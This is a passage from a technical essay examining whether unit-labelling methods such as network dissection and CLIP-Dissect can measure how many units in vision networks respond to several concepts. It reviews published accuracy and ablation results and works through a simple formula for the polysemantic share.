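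They consider WPMI a borderline case because it passed with some settings and failed with others. IoU passed both tests, so network dissection ranks labels by a sound measure. That doesn't justify network dissection's cutoff of 0.04, since a measure can rank labels correctly even if the cutoff for a match is low.

### How much of a unit does one label describe?

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used correlation, which passed both tests. It estimated how closely a unit's activation follows the presence of the labelled concept across all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, not only those that activate the unit most. Paid workers marked which pictures showed the concept for 100 random units in a ResNet-50 and another 100 in a vision transformer.

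The average correlation between CLIP-Dissect's labels and the units' activations was 0.15 or 0.18 in the ResNet-50 and 0.12 or 0.19 in the transformer, depending on how the researchers combined the workers' answers. A correlation of 0.18 means that the label accounts for about 3% of the variation in the unit's activation. Worker errors, which made up about 13% of answers in a pilot test, probably lowered these correlations, but even allowing for them, the labels leave most of the variation unexplained.

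In an automated version of the test, network dissection scored 0.12 in the ResNet-50, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that network dissection did worse because Broden lacks animal species. The same test includes a method that describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat. With ImageNet's class labels as the concepts, this method scored 0.18 using one concept and 0.29 using an average of 4.4. As with logical formulas, the gain doesn't show whether the extra concepts are related.

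Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, object that all these methods label even units with no well-defined function. They compare a unit's 99th-percentile activation with its median activation and treat a low ratio as a sign that the unit does not respond to anything in particular. For each remaining unit, they cluster the top images and label each cluster separately, so one unit can have several concepts. They then check each label with generated images.

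In the layer before the output of a ResNet-50, pictures generated from CLIP-Dissect's labels strongly activated the labeled unit 55% to 58% of the time, compared with 45% for network dissection. The method of Ji and colleagues reached 86%, though some of its lead may come from discarding unsuitable units and labels before the comparison. These percentages are averages across units, so they don't show what share of units match their labels. Two units would average 50% if each responded to half of its pictures, or if one responded to a quarter and the other to three quarters.

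### A lower share from 2026

The most recent published share is much lower than CLIP-Dissect's. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a pilot test of 100 randomly chosen units. For each unit, the researchers generated pictures that activate it, arranged four of them in a grid, and had a model describe and score the concepts in them. The average score was 2.24, and 28% of the units passed a threshold of 2.5. Sampling error alone means the true share could be from about 20% to 38%.

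The researchers call their threshold conservative, and the average score was so close to it that a slightly lower threshold could have raised the share considerably. The same test gave substantially better results for 100 features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of directions at a time. This comparison is more informative than the 28% figure because the same threshold applied to both groups. It suggests that a test using generated pictures and this scoring model can detect a single concept when there is one, and that many of the 72 units that failed did so because they respond to a mixture of concepts.

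## Does one label mean that a unit detects one concept?

The share of units without a label doesn't measure how many units are polysemantic, because a unit with one label may respond to several concepts and a unit without a label may detect just one. For example, network dissection labels 39% of the units in the conv5 layer of the Places205 AlexNet, but the polysemantic share could be higher or lower than the remaining 61%.

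A labelled unit can be polysemantic because dissection keeps only the best-matching concept and accepts a low overlap. In a ResNet-18, the label covers on average only 14% of a unit's region. La Rosa and colleagues, who counted units both above and below the cutoff, found 15% in an AlexNet and 7% in a DenseNet-161. The rest of the region may show the labelled object's surroundings, examples that annotators missed, or a second concept.

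Conversely, an unlabelled unit may detect one concept that is missing from the list. It may also respond to nothing that people can name, which makes it hard to interpret but not polysemantic. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng more cautiously describe the units below their cutoff as lacking a simple explanation.

Two invented layers of 100 units show how little the labelled share says about polysemantic units. Both layers have a labelled share of 40%:

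| | Layer A, one concept | Layer A, several concepts | Layer B, one concept | Layer B, several concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 36 | 4 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlabelled | 48 | 12 | 6 | 54 |
| All | 84 | 16 | 16 | 84 |

The subtraction gives 60% for both layers, but 16% of the units in layer A are polysemantic and 84% in layer B. If $L$ is the labelled share, $a$ the polysemantic fraction of the labelled units and $b$ the polysemantic fraction of the unlabelled ones, the polysemantic share $P$ is

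$$P = aL + b\,(1 - L)$$

The subtraction assumes that $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1. Dissection measures $L$ but neither of the other two.

The 40 ResNet-18 units that Mu and Andreas captioned allow a rough estimate of $a$ and $b$. Seven of the 26 labelled units and at least six of the 14 unlabelled ones are polysemantic, so $a$ is about 27% and $b$ about 43%. Subtracting the labelled share from 100% would give 35% polysemantic units, close to the 33% in the captions, but only because the two errors nearly cancel. With the same values of $a$ and $b$, about 37% of the Places205 AlexNet layer would be polysemantic instead of 61%. This estimate is weak because it relies on 40 units from another network.

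### How well the labels fit

Zhou and colleagues checked AlexNet's labels with paid online raters. Each rater saw fifteen pictures with the unit's active patches highlighted, together with a word or short phrase, and voted on whether it described most of the patches. Some phrases came from people and others from dissection, in random order, and the raters didn't know which was which. The test covered only units that people had already found interpretable. The last column of the table multiplies the number of those units by the acceptance rate of the dissection labels and divides by the size of the layer:

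| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases accepted | Dissection labels accepted | Apt dissection labels, share of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% | 22% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% | 28% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% | 35% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% | 40% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% | 54% |

Raters also rejected some of the human phrases, so the fair baseline for the 71% in conv5 is 91% rather than 100%. By that standard, the dissection labels are fairly good for conv5 and poor for conv1.

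The 54% does not measure the share of single-concept units, however, because the raters saw only a unit's strongest responses and nobody asked them to look for a second concept. More than one phrase can also fit the same responses. For example, people called one conv4 unit a detector of windows, while dissection labelled it "chequered", and both descriptions fit a wall of windows.

The check suggests that people would accept the best label for many units that fail the cutoff, since 54% is well above the 39% of units that pass it in the Places205 AlexNet.

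### What weaker activations show

The most direct way to find a second concept is to look beyond a unit's strongest responses. Oikarinen and Weng took the units with the best-scoring labels in a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, and sampled pictures from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of each unit's activations. The labels usually fitted the pictures from the top 0.1%, but many pictures from the top 1% and 5% showed quite different things that were only slightly related to the label. Colour labels fitted these wider samples better than object labels did.

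Some of this drift would occur even with perfect detectors. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures for each of its 1,000 classes, so the pictures of one class can fill only the top 0.1% of a unit's ranking. If a unit detects exactly one class, the pictures at 1% and 5% must show something else, however weakly the unit responds to them. Oikarinen and Weng similarly note that the probing images include few examples of each high-level concept. To tell whether the unit detects a second concept, we also need to know how strongly it responds to the lower-ranked pictures and whether those responses affect the network's answers.

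Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured that effect in a ResNet-50. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of its error) changed on each ImageNet validation picture. They then added up the changes, ignoring whether they were good or bad, and calculated what part of the total came from the pictures that activate the unit most:

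| Pictures, from highest activation | First layer | Last layer (layer4) | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 100 | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 14% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 55% | 85% | 77% |

CLIP-Dissect bases its labels on the top 100 pictures, which account for only 1.5% of the average unit's effect. Each of these pictures still matters more than most, since together they make up just 0.2% of the collection.

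A small percentage here doesn't show that a unit is polysemantic. ImageNet's validation set has about 5,900 pictures of dogs, from 118 breeds. If a unit detected only dogs, and every dog picture mattered equally, the top 100 pictures would account for 1.7% of its effect. The figures are also hard to apply to network dissection, although Oikarinen and Weng think it has a similar problem. Dissection keeps the top 0.5% of positions, which in a layer with 7 × 7 maps could be spread over almost a quarter of the pictures.

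### Several concepts for one unit

To describe the whole range of activations, Oikarinen and Weng model a unit as a weighted sum of concepts. The predicted activation for picture $x$ is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the picture shows concept $c_i$ and $w_i$ is the concept's weight. The probabilities come either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The program fits the weights on 70% of the pictures and adds concepts one by one, up to ten, until the prediction stops improving enough. A separate 20% of the pictures serves as the test.

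A single label can miss part of what a unit responds to, as with unit 136 in the last layer of the ResNet-50. Snowmobiles, skis and sleds activate it most strongly, but dogs and similar animals also activate it at lower levels. Methods that use only the images with the highest activations describe the snow and miss the dogs. The two are somewhat related, since sled dogs appear in snow, but "snow" alone would be misleading. By contrast, unit 140 responds to different kinds of birds at different activation levels, so "bird" describes most of its range.

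The weighted sums predict activations much better than single labels do. In the ResNet-50, the SigLIP version has an average correlation of 0.38 with the units' activations, compared with 0.12 for network dissection. In a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the figures are 0.44 and 0.20. The test may favour the SigLIP version because a second SigLIP model identified the concepts in each test picture, but that version still led when a model from a different family identified them.

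But a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. In a stricter test on the ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng replaced each unit's activation with the one predicted from its description. A perfect description would leave the network's loss unchanged and score 1, while predicting the unit's mean activation for every picture would score 0. Network dissection scored 0.017 and the SigLIP version 0.073. These low scores could come from units with many weak roles, patterns that have no name, or errors in the model that recognises the concepts. The scores therefore show that one label is far from a full description of a unit, but they don't show how many concepts the unit detects.

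La Rosa and colleagues counted polysemantic units over a wider range of activations. They used k-means, which groups similar values, to sort each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, and searched for a formula of up to three concepts for each range. They then inspected 128 random units in a ResNet-18 and counted a unit as polysemantic unless the labels from all its ranges were related. About 85% were polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the strongest activations alone. Unit 368, for example, responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, while unit 455 responds to streets in every range, in increasingly specific settings.

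The 85% figure depends on how one treats the weakest activations. In the lowest range, 93% of the units got a default label, usually a union of colours like those the search returns for untrained networks. If every such label had counted as an unrelated concept, at most about 7% of units could have been classed as not polysemantic. About 15% were, so La Rosa and colleagues must not have counted at least some default labels as unrelated concepts, but they don't state a rule. A more lenient rule could lower the 85%.

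They also tested whether each range matters to the network by masking its activations. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of the network's answers, and masking any of the other four changed 12% to 14%. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations, which dissection examines, changed 12.9%. Weaker activations therefore affect the answers too. But the lowest range has default labels and still affects the answers almost as much as the others do. An effect on the answers therefore doesn't prove that a range has its own concept.

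### Concepts that need several units

Network dissection looks for the concept that best matches a given unit. With Net2Vec, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) instead looked for the combination of units that best matches a given concept. Their method learns a weight for each unit so that the weighted sum of the activation maps marks out the concept. They found that most concepts need several units and that one unit often helps to encode several concepts. For objects, they recommend combinations of 16 units, a setting that *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces* (2023) uses in its comparison.

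If a layer of $n$ units encodes each of $N$ concepts with a combination of 16 units, the average unit belongs to $16N/n$ combinations. The 256 conv5 units of the Places365 AlexNet match 40 objects, which would give an average of 2.5 objects per unit, so some units would have to encode more than one. A layer could therefore have a detector for each of 40 objects and still use most of its units for more than one object.

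However, a unit can belong to a combination without detecting the combination's concept. A unit that detects sky can help to locate airplanes because airplanes are often surrounded by sky, even if the unit never responds to an airplane. Net2Vec is good evidence that one unit rarely captures everything a layer encodes about a concept, but it is less direct evidence about how many units are polysemantic.

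### Removing units

If a unit labelled "snow" detects snow, removing it should harm the recognition of snowy scenes. Bau and colleagues approached this from the other side in 2020, using the VGG-16 trained on Places365. They set each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining, and ranked the units by the damage to one class. For ski resorts, the four most important units turned out to detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed whole groups:

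| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance is 50%) | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes follow the same pattern. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units lowers its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowers it by only 3.6 percentage points. Bau and colleagues conclude that the object detectors are not spurious, because each unit is important to a specific set of classes.

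The labels of the four ski-resort units make sense, which supports them as descriptions of what the units contribute to that class. But removing a unit that detects both snow and dogs could harm the class just as much. Testing for this would require checking whether removing the "snow" unit also harms classes unrelated to snow. With 365 classes and 512 units, the average unit is among the four most important for 2.9 classes, so a unit could easily have a second role.

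Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes match their concepts better than units important to one class or none. This suggests that many widely used units detect something common, such as trees, rather than a mix of unrelated things. If a unit also detected a second concept, more of its region would usually fall outside its label, which would lower its IoU.

They ran a more direct test on a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing 20 tree units erased more than half of the tree area from the pictures. In the examples they show, other objects stayed in place, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. The label correctly predicts the effect of removing these units as a group, but not necessarily the effect of removing each one.

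Labels are a poorer guide to what single units do in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng found the unit that contributed most to the network's answer for each picture and guessed the answer from that unit's label alone. They guessed correctly for 10.3% of pictures with their own labels and 3.4% with those from network dissection, both far above the 0.1% expected by chance. Network dissection was at a disadvantage because Broden lacks most of ImageNet's class names. Oikarinen and Weng did not expect high accuracy, because the unit with the largest contribution often has a completely different role from the class.

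### A measure for comparing networks

Zhou and colleagues match single units with single concepts because they want to measure how disentangled a representation is and they regard the IoU as comparable across networks. They acknowledge that a concept often corresponds to a combination of several units, and they did not design the count to show how many units are polysemantic. When comparing networks, it may not matter that some labelled units are polysemantic and some unlabelled ones are not, provided that each error is about the same size in all of them.

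This defence works well for the rotation experiment, which applies the same pictures, concepts and cutoff to two versions of one layer. It works less well for comparing a network trained on Places with one trained on ImageNet. Broden suits scenes better than animals, so dissection may miss more single-concept units in one network than in the other.

Even a fair comparison of labelled shares says little about polysemantic shares. The formula for $P$ can be rewritten as

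$$P = b - (b - a)\,L$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same in both networks, the difference in polysemantic share is only $b - a$ times the difference in labelled share. In the 40 units that Mu and Andreas captioned, $b - a$ is about 0.16, so a network with a labelled share ten percentage points higher would have a polysemantic share only about 1.6 points lower.
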